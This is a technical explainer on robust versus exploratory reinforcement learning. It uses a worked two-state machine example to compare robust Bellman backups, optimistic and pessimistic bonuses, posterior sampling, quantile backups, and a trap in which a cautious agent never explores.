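# Robustness versus exploration in reinforcement learning with unknown transition dynamics

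## Planning when the transition probabilities are unknown

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. An action usually brings some reward now and also changes the situation in which the agent acts next, so the agent needs a model of how actions change the world to plan. If it has to estimate this model from limited data, it will get the model partly wrong, and a plan that looks best under the estimate can do badly in practice.

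Two lines of research respond to this problem in opposite ways. In robust planning, the agent evaluates each plan under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, and chooses the plan that performs best. In research on exploration, the agent favors the actions it has tried least, because it can learn the most from them. Both approaches require the same formal framework.

### A machine with two states

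The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a policy's value as the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and one can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after any given step.

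In one example, a machine is either working or broken, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A working machine can run fast, which has a reward of 19 and leaves it working with probability 0.8, or carefully, which has a reward of 13 and leaves it working with probability 0.9. The only action for a broken machine is a repair attempt, which has a reward of −4 and succeeds with probability 0.2.

The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. Computing a state's value in this way is a Bellman backup. For the policy that always runs fast, the values are 100 for a working machine and 50 for a broken one, and a backup returns the same numbers:

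working: 19 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50) = 19 + 0.9 × 90 = 100

broken: −4 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50) = −4 + 0.9 × 60 = 50

A planner who did not have these values could start from zeros and repeat the backup. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9, so the numbers converge. To find the best policy, the planner uses the action with the larger result at every backup. Running carefully for one step gives 13 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50) = 98.5, which is less than 100, so running fast is optimal.

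The planner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself. Even a planner that knows the exact figure of 0.8 cannot tell whether the machine will break today. More data does not reduce this uncertainty, but the backup already averages over it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more observations reduce it. For example, the planner may have estimated the figure of 0.8 from past records when the true figure is 0.7. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) makes the same distinction between the risk of acting on unreliable estimates and the risk that belongs to the environment.

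Even a small error can matter. If running fast really keeps the machine working with probability 0.7, the value of always running fast is 77, not 100, which is less than the 88.6 from always running carefully. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) start from this sensitivity in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They regard estimation errors as the limiting factor in applying Markov decision processes to real problems.

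### Planning for the worst kernel in a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set, which contains the kernels the agent protects itself against and is centred on the nominal kernel. The robust value of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst kernel in the set, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest robust value. Besides Nilim and El Ghaoui, the standard source is Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), a technical report that became a journal article in 2005.

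One common uncertainty set is the total-variation ball. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The ball of radius ρ around a nominal distribution contains every distribution within distance ρ of it.

Most of the theory adds an assumption called rectangularity: the worst case gets chosen separately for each state and action. (A weaker version chooses separately for each state only.) It is usual to picture an adversary who picks the kernel after seeing the policy. In Iyengar's formulation, rectangularity means that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not limit its choices later. The worst case then splits into many small problems, one inside each backup, and this gives the robust Bellman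 equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ × min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the reward, U(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows for action a in state s, and s′ runs over the possible next states.

For a total-variation ball one can do the inner minimisation by hand. Take probability ρ away from the best next state and give it to the worst. (If the best state has less than ρ to give, continue with the second best.) With ρ = 0.1 for running fast, the 0.8 chance of staying in the working state falls to 0.7 and the chance of breaking rises to 0.3:

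19 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50) = 19 + 0.9 × 85 = 95.5

The ordinary backup gave 100, so one step of pessimism lowers the value by 4.5. Pessimism here means valuing an uncertain action near the low end of what the data allow. The loss recurs at every step. If the repair attempt also has radius 0.1, repeating the robust backup until the values converge gives 55 for the working machine and 5 for the broken one. Each value falls by 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, which is nearly half the working machine's original value.

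There is an equivalent formula for the inner minimum, which Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove for balls of this kind. It is the largest value, over a number η, of

η − E[(η − V)₊] − ρ × (η − min V)₊

where E is the average under the nominal distribution, min V is the lowest value of any state, and (x)₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. At η = 100 the example gives 100 − 10 − 5 = 85, the same average as before. The formula is useful because a learner can estimate E from samples of the nominal environment, without ever sampling from the worst kernel. It also contains min V, the value of the worst state anywhere, including states that the nominal kernel never reaches, and this is where support shift enters.

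Now suppose that the planner has much better records for running carefully, so that the radius for that action is only 0.02. Its robust backup is 13 + 0.9 × (0.88 × 100 + 0.12 × 50) = 97.6, against 95.5 for running fast, so the ranking reverses. It stays reversed when the backup runs to convergence: the robust value of always running carefully is 68.4, against 55. The ranking reverses because the planner knows one action better than the other, not because of pessimism alone. If both actions had radius 0.1, each would lose 4.5 and running fast would still rank higher. Iyengar also defines an optimistic value, which uses the maximum over the set instead of the minimum, and the same theorems hold for it.

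Robust policies of this kind can be computed efficiently. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states and ten actions, robust value iteration needed about as many iterations as the ordinary method and took a little under twice as long.

### What rectangularity leaves out

The drawback of rectangularity is that it lets the adversary behave inconsistently. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, then reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. One unknown number, the share of blue balls, governs both stages, but rectangularity lets the worst case use a different share at each stage, as though there were two urns. In an infinite-horizon problem, it also lets the adversary change the kernel on every visit to the same state, even when the real environment never changes. This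 freedom makes a difference to a policy that learns, although Iyengar proves that it does not affect the value of a policy that always treats the same state in the same way.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much a policy can gain by learning from what it observes. From a start state, the agent takes one of two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1, the other to a state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The agent does not know which action is the good one, but it is the same one every time. A policy that ignores what it has observed can do no better than choose at random on each visit, which guarantees an expected discounted return of 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once and then uses the outcome to pick the good action on every later visit guarantees 4.29. Under full rectangularity, the adversary chooses where each action leads separately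 and can send both to the state with no reward, so there is nothing to learn and every policy has a robust value of 0. Grand-Clément proves that whenever the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. The robust backup therefore assigns no value to the information an action would bring.

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui derive their uncertainty sets by assuming that the kernel is fixed, since good statistics exist for that case. For finite-horizon problems, they openly compromise by planning against a kernel that may vary over time, because they can solve that problem efficiently.

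### Two reasons to be robust

The mathematics so far does not depend on the purpose of the uncertainty set. The literature uses these sets for two different purposes, and using the same word for both causes a good deal of confusion.

The older purpose of robustness is to protect against estimation error when the agent has only a sample of the behaviour of a single, unchanging environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a history of observations to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. If the region contains the true kernel, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's true performance, though it may be much too low. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) object that this criterion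 judges a policy only by its performance under a single pessimistic kernel, and that choosing the set before the policy can lead to more caution than intended.

Such a set should shrink as the agent collects data. Iyengar defines confidence regions using relative entropy, with a radius inversely proportional to n, the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. Measured in total variation, the radius is proportional to 1/√n. For two possible next states and 95 percent confidence, it is about 0.98/√n. The radius of 0.1 for running fast therefore corresponds to about 96 trials, and the radius of 0.02 for running carefully to about 2,400.

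Iyengar also measured how much reward is lost through such caution, using randomly generated problems in which the only decision is when to stop. The problems had 100 or 200 states, and the estimates came from one long simulated path. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policy lost roughly 15 percent of the reward when the estimate was exactly right, but its worst-case reward was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. These results came from three simulation runs, and Iyengar called them preliminary.

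The other purpose is protection against a change between training and deployment. An agent may learn in a simulator and then control a real robot, or learn to order stock from last year's demand and then face this year's. Lu and colleagues treat the nominal kernel as the training environment and the ball around it as the range of environments the agent may meet in deployment. They call this gap epistemic uncertainty too, which is true in the sense that data from the deployment environment would reduce it, but their agent interacts only with the training environment. More training episodes would locate the centre of the ball more precisely but give no information about how far the deployment environment may lie from it. The radius ρ is therefore a judgement made from outside the data, and it does not shrink as training continues.

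An uncertainty set can guard against estimation error or against changes in the dynamics at deployment, and confusing these purposes leads to mistakes. If a designer keeps a fixed radius to guard against estimation error, the policy stays more cautious than necessary after the error has gone. Shrinking a set meant for deployment changes because training data are plentiful removes the protection just before the agent needs it.

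### Regret and robust regret

The two purposes also call for different measures of success. Suppose that learning proceeds in K episodes and that the agent follows policy πₖ in episode k. Regret is the value lost over the course of learning compared with always following the best policy:

Regret(K) = Σ over k = 1, …, K of [ V(best policy) − V(πₖ) ]

where V is the value in the true environment from the starting state. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode goes to zero, and in that sense the agent learns the task. Robust regret, which Lu and colleagues use, has the same form, but both terms are robust values and the best policy is the one with the highest robust value.

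The machine example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose every episode begins with a working machine and the nominal kernel is correct for the training environment. The radii remain 0.1 for running fast and for repair, and 0.02 for running carefully.

| Policy | Value under the nominal kernel | Regret per episode | Robust value | Robust regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run fast | 100 | 0 | 55 | 13.4 |
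| Always run carefully | 88.6 | 11.4 | 68.4 | 0 |

If the radii represent estimation error, regret is the right measure because the agent will keep operating the same machine. Running that machine fast is in fact better, so an agent loses 11.4 per episode for as long as it stays careful. If the radii represent possible differences after deployment, robust regret is the right measure. An agent that has mastered the training machine by running it fast then loses 13.4 per episode against the robust benchmark, and more practice on the same machine will not change that. The two benchmarks converge when estimation error falls and the set shrinks to the true kernel, but they may remain different when the deployment set is fixed.

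Epistemic uncertainty is greatest early in learning, so an agent then has most reason to be careful about its interaction policy, the policy it follows while collecting data. This caution conflicts with exploration, because new data are also most valuable early and a robust backup penalizes the most informative actions most. In the example, an agent with 96 trials of running fast switches to running carefully. It then collects more data on running carefully but none on running fast, so the radius that made running fast look bad stays at 0.1 and a self-confirming trap begins. An agent that keeps running fast to learn more avoids the trap, but the true probability may be 0.7, and it may be losing a lot of reward in each episode. According to Song and colleagues, robustness is valuable early, but the same fixed caution can later block the exploration that the agent needs to find the best policy.

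## How the same uncertainty becomes a bonus or a penalty

In the machine example, the agent switches to running carefully because it scores each action by the worst distribution in a total-variation ball. Moving probability ρ from the worst next state to the best gives the best distribution in each action's ball. Scored this way, running fast is worth 19 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50) = 104.5, and running carefully is worth 13 + 0.9 × (0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 50) = 99.4. The full ranges are 100 ± 4.5 for running fast and 98.5 ± 0.9 for running carefully. With the same data, an agent that uses the upper ends of these ranges runs the machine fast, and one that uses the lower ends runs it carefully.

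Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put both attitudes into one formula. They study bandits, which are decision problems with a single state where each action pays a random reward. The agent scores action a by

m(a) + c / √n(a)

where m(a) is the average reward so far, n(a) is the number of trials and c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true averages of all k actions lie within √(2 log(k/δ)) / √n(a) of the observed ones. Setting c to plus √(2 log(k/δ)) gives optimism, and setting it to minus the same number gives pessimism. With c = 0 the agent is greedy, meaning that it takes its estimates at face value.

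### Optimistic backups

Most reinforcement learning algorithms with proven regret bounds are optimistic. The simplest is R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. The agent treats a state-action pair as known once it has tried that action in that state a set number of times. For known pairs it uses the estimated transition probabilities. For all others it plans as if the action led to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. In the machine example that state would be worth 19 / (1 − 0.9) = 190, against 100 for a working machine, so the agent seeks out actions it has not tried enough. After enough trials the estimate replaces the imaginary state, and the agent then favors the action only if it really is good.

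UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses a gradually narrowing uncertainty set instead of a threshold. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) describes the agent as optimising over the whole set of plausible kernels. UCRL2's backup is the robust Bellman equation with a maximum in place of the inner minimum. It measures distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total-variation distance, so its inner step is the same transfer of probability that gave 104.5 above.

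UCBVI does without the set of kernels and adds a bonus to the value directly. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for tasks with episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from observed frequencies. It then works backwards from the last step, and at each step h it computes

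Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′) + 7HL / √N(s,a)

Here N(s,a) is the number of visits to the pair and L = ln(5SAT/δ), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps and δ the accepted probability of failure. The agent caps each result at H, the most reward an episode can bring, and at the result from the previous episode. A pair it has never tried gets the full H. V_h(s) is the highest Q_h(s,a) over the actions, and during the episode the agent takes the action with the highest Q_h(s,a).

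Putting the bonus on the value improves the regret bound because the expected next value is a single number, whereas a kernel has S unknown probabilities for each state and action. Leaving out logarithms, the bound for UCRL2 grows as HS√(AT) and the bound for UCBVI as H√(SAT). Azar and colleagues also give a second bonus, which replaces the crude factor H with the estimated variance of the next value. For large T, this lowers the bound to √(HSAT), which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the same saving of √H when the kernel depends on the step.

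The constants can make the simple bonus too large to be useful. With ten states, two actions, ten-step episodes, 100,000 total steps and δ = 0.05, L is about 19, and the bonus stays above the cap of 10 until a pair has about 17,900 visits. The average pair gets 5,000 visits in the whole run, so the scores hardly guide the agent at this scale. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) argues that a bonus with a fixed logarithm is larger than necessary, and that the excess adds a logarithmic factor to the regret itself, not just to the proven bound. The evidence for this is a lower bound for the corresponding bandit algorithm.

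### Pessimistic backups

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) presents a similar procedure for offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The agent again works backwards from the last step and estimates the reward plus the expected next value, but it then subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) where UCBVI adds a bonus. Jin, Yang and Wang write that the penalty "simply flips the sign of the bonus function". The agent cuts the result off at zero and at the most reward still available, then chooses the action with the highest score.

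Any Γ works if, with a chosen high probability, it exceeds the error of the estimated backup at every state and action simultaneously. Jin and colleagues derive a formula for Γ in models that are linear in a set of features. If each state–action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to a constant divided by √(N(s,a) + 1), which depends on visits in the same way as the bonus.

Visit counts are of little use in large problems, where an agent seldom sees exactly the same state twice, so exploration methods use novelty scores instead. In random network distillation, for instance, one neural network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network, and its error is large on unfamiliar inputs. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) uses this error, which online methods add to the reward, as a penalty in offline learning.

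The effect of the penalty depends on where the agent subtracts it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) points out that an offline method trains only on state-action pairs from the dataset, none of which are novel, so a penalty on their rewards is close to zero. The agent must instead subtract the penalty from the value of the next action, which may come from outside the dataset. The two versions would be equivalent if the agent could compute exact values for every pair.

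### Posterior sampling

A third approach samples from the plausible environments instead of using either end of the interval. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) give the agent a posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments given the data. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment at random from the posterior, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends.

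Suppose two actions bring the same immediate reward and differ only in the expected value of the next state. The agent has tried action A 10,000 times and estimates this value at 10.0. It has tried action B 100 times and estimates 10.3. The value of the next state has a standard deviation of 5 for both actions, so the standard errors of the estimates are 5/√10,000 = 0.05 and 5/√100 = 0.5. If the posteriors are roughly normal with these widths and the agent draws one value from each, the draw for B is higher about 72 percent of the time. If the estimate for B were 9.7 instead, its draw would still be higher about 28 percent of the time. An agent that chooses the action with the higher draw therefore keeps trying an uncertain action that looks worse, but less and less often as evidence against it builds up.

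Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that if an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound proved by the standard argument, the expected regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice that bound. The proof uses the fact that, given the same data, the true environment and the one sampled from the posterior have the same distribution, so their best values are equal on average. The guarantee for posterior sampling is weaker in one respect, since it holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior, not for each environment separately.

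They also explain why sampling often does better in practice. In one of their test problems, the agent has no choices. It moves from a start state to one of 2N other states at random and receives a reward of 0 or 1, depending on the state. After 1,000 episodes, a plain average of the rewards would be accurate, but UCRL2's optimistic estimate became less accurate as they added states, while the sampled estimate remained stable. UCRL2 is optimistic about every state separately, which amounts to assuming that all of its estimates are too low at once, and that is very unlikely. The same rectangularity assumption that makes robust values too low therefore makes optimistic values too high.

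### The quantile backup

Song and colleagues make the choice between optimism and pessimism a single number. Their agent also keeps a posterior over the transition probabilities, starting from a uniform prior and updating it with the observed counts. The backup replaces the expected next value with its posterior α-quantile:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ × (α-quantile of Σ p(s′) V(s′)) ]

To compute it, one can draw many next-state distributions p from the posterior, calculate the expected next value under each, and take the α-quantile of the results. Because the quantile applies to the expected next value rather than the next value itself, an agent with α = 0.1 allows for unfavourable probabilities (epistemic uncertainty) but averages over the luck of each transition (aleatoric uncertainty). Guo and colleagues had used a related backup for offline learning. It draws N distributions from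 the agent's belief and uses the k-th lowest expected next value, where k = 1 is the most pessimistic choice and k = N the most optimistic.

A low quantile gives a performance guarantee, but the quantile may have to be very low. Suppose the true value of a policy must exceed the computed value in every state with posterior probability 90 percent. With ten states, Song and colleagues' result requires a quantile of about 1 percent in each backup, because an error in any state could break the guarantee. Maximising the quantile of the policy's whole value would be less conservative, but that problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

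Their Theorem 1 describes how far the quantile moves the value of a fixed policy once there are many data. Before discounting, the average shift from a single backup is

z_α × (standard deviation of the next value) / √(number of visits)

where z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. With many visits, the posterior of the expected next value is close to a normal distribution centred on the estimate, and its standard deviation is the standard error. The α-quantile lies z_α standard errors from the centre. The estimate itself also has random error, but this error averages out to zero over possible datasets, so only the z_α term remains on average.

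The uncertainty term changes sign at α = 0.5 because a normal distribution is symmetric, so its median equals its mean and z₀.₅ = 0. Lower quantiles lie below the mean, which makes the term a penalty, and higher quantiles lie above it, which makes the term a bonus. With few data the posterior can be skewed, and then the median is only roughly neutral.

In full, the theorem covers the value over the whole future. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, I is the identity matrix, N is the total number of observations, and V_α and V are the quantile value and the true value, then

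√N × (I − γP)(V_α − V) → a normal distribution with mean γ z_α σ and standard deviation γσ

in each state. Here σ is the standard deviation of the next value divided by the square root of the share of observations that fall in that state. Undoing the factor (I − γP) adds up the shifts along the policy's future path, as repeated backups turned a loss of 4.5 into 45 in the machine example. With γ = 0.9, the total is at most nine times the largest one-step shift.

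For actions A and B, the standard errors of 0.05 and 0.5 give these scores:

| α | z_α | Score of A | Score of B | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.28 | 9.94 | 9.66 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.30 | B |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 10.06 | 10.94 | B |

The agent's choice changes at an α of about 0.25. Below that, the agent takes A, so the count for B stays at 100 and its score stays at 9.66. Further trials of A push its score up towards 10.0, which moves the agent further from choosing B.

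### Why optimistic errors correct themselves

Suppose B is really worth 9.5 and its first 100 trials were lucky. An agent with α = 0.9 chooses B and gives up 0.5 each time. The new trials lower the estimate and shrink the bonus. If they average 9.5, B's score drops below A's after about 256 more trials, and the agent stops choosing B, having given up about 128 in total.

Suppose that B really is worth 10.3. An agent with α = 0.1 loses 0.3 at every choice. The loss per choice is smaller, but the total passes 128 after 427 choices and keeps growing, because the agent makes no new observations of B that could change the score.

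The standard proof of regret bounds for optimistic algorithms, which both Osband and Van Roy and Pacchiano and colleagues set out, rests on this difference. Write Ṽ(π) for the agent's own score of the policy π it chose. The loss in one episode is

V(best policy) − V(π) = [ V(best policy) − Ṽ(π) ] + [ Ṽ(π) − V(π) ]

For an optimistic agent, the score is at least as high as the best true value, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The second bracket is the error in the agent's score of the policy it is following. If the loss is large, this error must be large too, and the episode produces data about the states and actions that caused the error.

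With pessimism, the agent's score is at most the true value of its policy, so the second bracket is zero or negative and the loss is at most the first bracket. The size of the first bracket depends on how well the agent knows the best policy, which it may never follow.

If a pessimistic agent undervalues an action but still takes it, the new data correct the score. The error persists if the agent avoids the action. A greedy agent can make the same lasting error. Azar and colleagues warn that an agent that simply trusts its estimates may settle on a policy too early and never learn the best one.

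Even optimism works only while the upper end of the interval stays above the true value. Suppose that B is worth 10.3 but its first 100 trials averaged 9.3, two standard errors too low. At α = 0.9, B scores 9.94 and A scores 10.06, so the optimistic agent abandons B too. The logarithm L in UCBVI is meant to prevent this by widening the intervals until, with probability 1 − δ, their upper ends stay above the true values for all pairs in all episodes at once. This is a large part of why the bonus is so big.

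Pessimism can do harm in the long run, even though the shift in Theorem 1 shrinks as 1/√N for any fixed α. Song and colleagues assume that the data come from following the policy they evaluate, and that every state on its path keeps receiving a fixed, positive share of the visits. If a policy always takes A, the bias in the value of A vanishes. But the share of visits that go to B falls to zero, so the theorem does not apply to B, and its penalty stays at 0.64 however large N becomes. Song and colleagues' remedy is to raise α as learning proceeds.

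### When the data are fixed

The argument against pessimism so far depends on the agent being able to try B again. In offline learning it cannot, so optimistic errors persist. The agent picks the action with the highest score, even if that score is an overestimate, and no new data arrive to correct it.

Jin and colleagues show how bad this can be even for a greedy agent. Suppose a dataset contains one trial each of 100 actions worth zero and 10,000 trials of an action worth 1, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in the rewards. The highest of the 100 single rewards will be about 2.5 on average, so a greedy agent will usually choose a worthless action over the good one. A bonus for rarely tried actions makes this mistake even more likely. A penalty of three standard errors lowers the lucky action's score to about −0.5 and the good one's only to 0.97. Jin and colleagues use the term "spurious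 correlation" for this problem, in which the random error that inflates an action's score also leads the agent to choose it.

With the penalty, the loss is provably at most twice the sum of the penalties Γ along the best policy's path. Poorly covered actions off that path no longer affect this bound, however many there are. If the dataset covers the best policy well, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

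Xiao and colleagues dispute that this makes pessimism optimal. For bandits with a fixed number of trials per action, they prove that optimistic, greedy and pessimistic agents all have the same worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. Pessimism does well when the dataset contains many trials of at least one good action, while optimism does well when it contains many trials of all the bad ones, since the agent can then rule those out. They found cases of both kinds in simulations with 100 actions.

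Xiao and colleagues do find that the first condition is easier to meet. If the well-tried actions are a random five out of ten, the bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with at least 99.6 percent probability. With two actions the figure is only 50 percent, so for A and B alone the case for caution is weak even offline. They also show that pessimism does better when the loss is measured relative to how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the data, a criterion close in spirit to Jin and colleagues' bound. In practice, the case for offline pessimism seems to depend on where datasets come from. Records of human drivers or medical treatment mostly show people doing something reasonable, so they usually contain a good action with many trials.

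Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, turn offline pessimism into a method for large problems. The agent first learns a model of the environment from the dataset. It then divides state–action pairs into known ones, where it can trust the model to be accurate, and unknown ones. It alters the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Finally, it looks for the best policy in this altered model.

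The construction is R-max with the sign reversed. Kidambi and colleagues note that R-max already divided pairs into known and unknown, though not for pessimism. If rewards in the machine example could range from −19 to 19 and κ were 19, HALT would be worth −190 and the imaginary state of R-max would be worth 190. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares MOReL with MOPO, a similar method from the same year as MOReL that subtracts a graded penalty instead of cutting off unknown pairs.

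Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the penalised model is approximately a lower bound on its true value, but the approximation can be loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the model error on the known pairs is 0.01 in total variation, then with γ = 0.9 the computed value may exceed the true one by up to 1.8, where the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99 it may exceed the true value by up to 198, where values range only from −100 to 100.

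The experiments are more encouraging. They used four simulated walking and running tasks, with five datasets of a million steps each per task. The agent trained four neural networks to model the dynamics and treated a state-action pair as unknown when their predictions differed by more than a threshold. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of the 20 cases, against 5 for the next best method, although Kidambi and colleagues took the competitors' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods.

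They also planned in the learned model without the penalty. At first this worked about as well as some earlier offline methods, but on three of the four tasks performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. They attribute these drops to the agent exploiting errors in the model. With the penalty, performance rose almost steadily.

Guo and colleagues object that such penalties can be too cautious. The agent may be unsure which of several states an action leads to, but if those states are all about equally good, there is no reason to penalize the action. The quantile backup avoids this problem because its shift depends on how much the values of the possible next states differ.

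Pessimism does not make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced data from a partly trained policy with the same amount from a random one, the score fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on the Hopper task and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant. They prove that in the worst case every offline method suffers a loss of this kind when the dataset leaves out states the best policy would reach.

This is also why the argument for pessimism no longer applies once the agent can gather data. Jin and colleagues' bound adds up the penalties along the path of the best policy, and with a fixed dataset the agent can't change them. An agent that interacts with the environment, even one that trained offline first, can reduce those penalties by collecting data along that path. At α = 0.1, B would overtake A's current score after about 310 visits, 210 more than it has, if its estimate held at 10.3. An online agent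 could make those visits at any time, and if the estimate is right they would bring more reward than A does, but it never will as long as it keeps α at 0.1.

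## How a worst-case agent stops learning

A self-confirming trap keeps the cautious agent away from action B, because the agent's preferred action produces no data that could change its belief. Song and colleagues prove that such a trap can last forever. Control engineers call a related failure the turn-off phenomenon.

### An agent that never probes

The proof uses a small decision problem. At the start, the agent can take a safe action, which gives reward c and returns it to the start, or a probe, which gives no reward and moves it to a green or red test state. In a test state, the agent can take the safe action, which gives reward c and keeps it there, or gamble, which gives no immediate reward and moves it to a final state it can never leave.

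The agent knows the rewards but considers two transition kernels possible. Under the good kernel, the probe leads to the green state, and the gamble leads to a final state with a reward of 1 at every step. Under the bad kernel, the probe leads to the red state, and the gamble leads to a final state with no reward. The probe therefore reveals which kernel is true, but the safe action does not, because it has the same outcome under both.

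With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, playing safe forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Under the good kernel, an agent that probes and then gambles gets nothing for two steps and 1 at every step after that, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Under the bad kernel, an agent that probes and then plays safe gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Probing can therefore gain 3.1 or lose 0.5.

Suppose the agent plans with the quantile backup at a fixed α, and let μ be the probability it gives to the good kernel. Proposition 3 assumes that α is at most 1 − μ (for example, α = 0.1 and μ = 0.5). It also assumes that c is less than γ², so that probing pays under the good kernel. The proof has four steps:

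1. In a test state, the gamble leads to a value of 10 with probability μ and to a value of 0 with probability 1 − μ. Since 1 − μ is at least α, the α-quantile is 0. Playing safe is worth c / (1 − γ) = 5, so both test states get a score of 5.
2. At the start, the probe scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and playing safe scores 5. Waiting does not help, since one safe step followed by the probe scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55. The agent plays safe.
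3. The agent is now back at the start. Both kernels gave this outcome a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the new probability of the good kernel is μ × 1 / (μ × 1 + (1 − μ) × 1) = μ. With the same state and the same belief, the agent plays safe again, and it does so at every later step.
4. If the good kernel is true, the best policy is worth γ² / (1 − γ) and the agent's policy is worth c / (1 − γ). Adding up the difference over T steps gives

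Regret(T) = T × (γ² − c) / (1 − γ)

With these numbers, regret grows by 3.1 per step because it counts the loss of discounted future value again at every step. The agent misses less reward than that in any single step, since it earns 0.5 per step when it could earn 1 from the third step on. Both losses grow in proportion to time.

The mistake is in step 1. An agent in the green state would know that the kernel is good and would gamble, so the green state is worth 9. The quantile backup values it at only 5 because it evaluates every future state with the agent's current belief.

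Song and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations of RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent starts near a tiny reward at one end of a row of states and must travel to the other end for a large one. With six states, an agent with α = 0.1 stayed near the start and earned little more than the local reward of 0.005, while an agent with α = 0.5 reached the far end more often. With ten states, agents with α = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. These results, averaged over 100 runs, suggest that the trap does not depend on the artificial two-kernel belief in the proof, and that a neutral quantile (α = 0.5) is not always enough to avoid it.

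### What the trap depends on

The proof relies on a low, fixed α, a safe action that carries no information, and a planner that does not account for future learning. Changing any one of these can let the agent keep learning.

When α exceeds 1 − μ, the quantile of the gamble's outcome jumps from 0 to 10. The test states then score 9 and the probe scores 8.1, so the agent probes. At μ = 0.5, the agent probes whenever α is above 0.5.

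A greedy planner, which uses plain averages, also ignores future learning. At μ = 0.5, it values the gamble at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the 5 from playing safe, so it never probes either. It would probe only if μ were above 0.62. Pessimism raises this threshold to 0.9 at α = 0.1.

*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies a series of agents who each choose the action that looks best to them, given the shared record of earlier choices. After N₀ initial trials of each action, pessimistic agents never try the better one again with probability at least of order 1/√N₀, however pessimistic they are. The same bound holds for agents with no bias.

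The safe action's lack of information matters just as much. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy agent can get stuck. Its central concept is a decoy, a false model that the agent considers possible. The decoy's best policy performs poorly in reality, but the decoy correctly predicts everything the agent observes while following that policy. In Song and colleagues' example, the bad kernel is a decoy for the good one.

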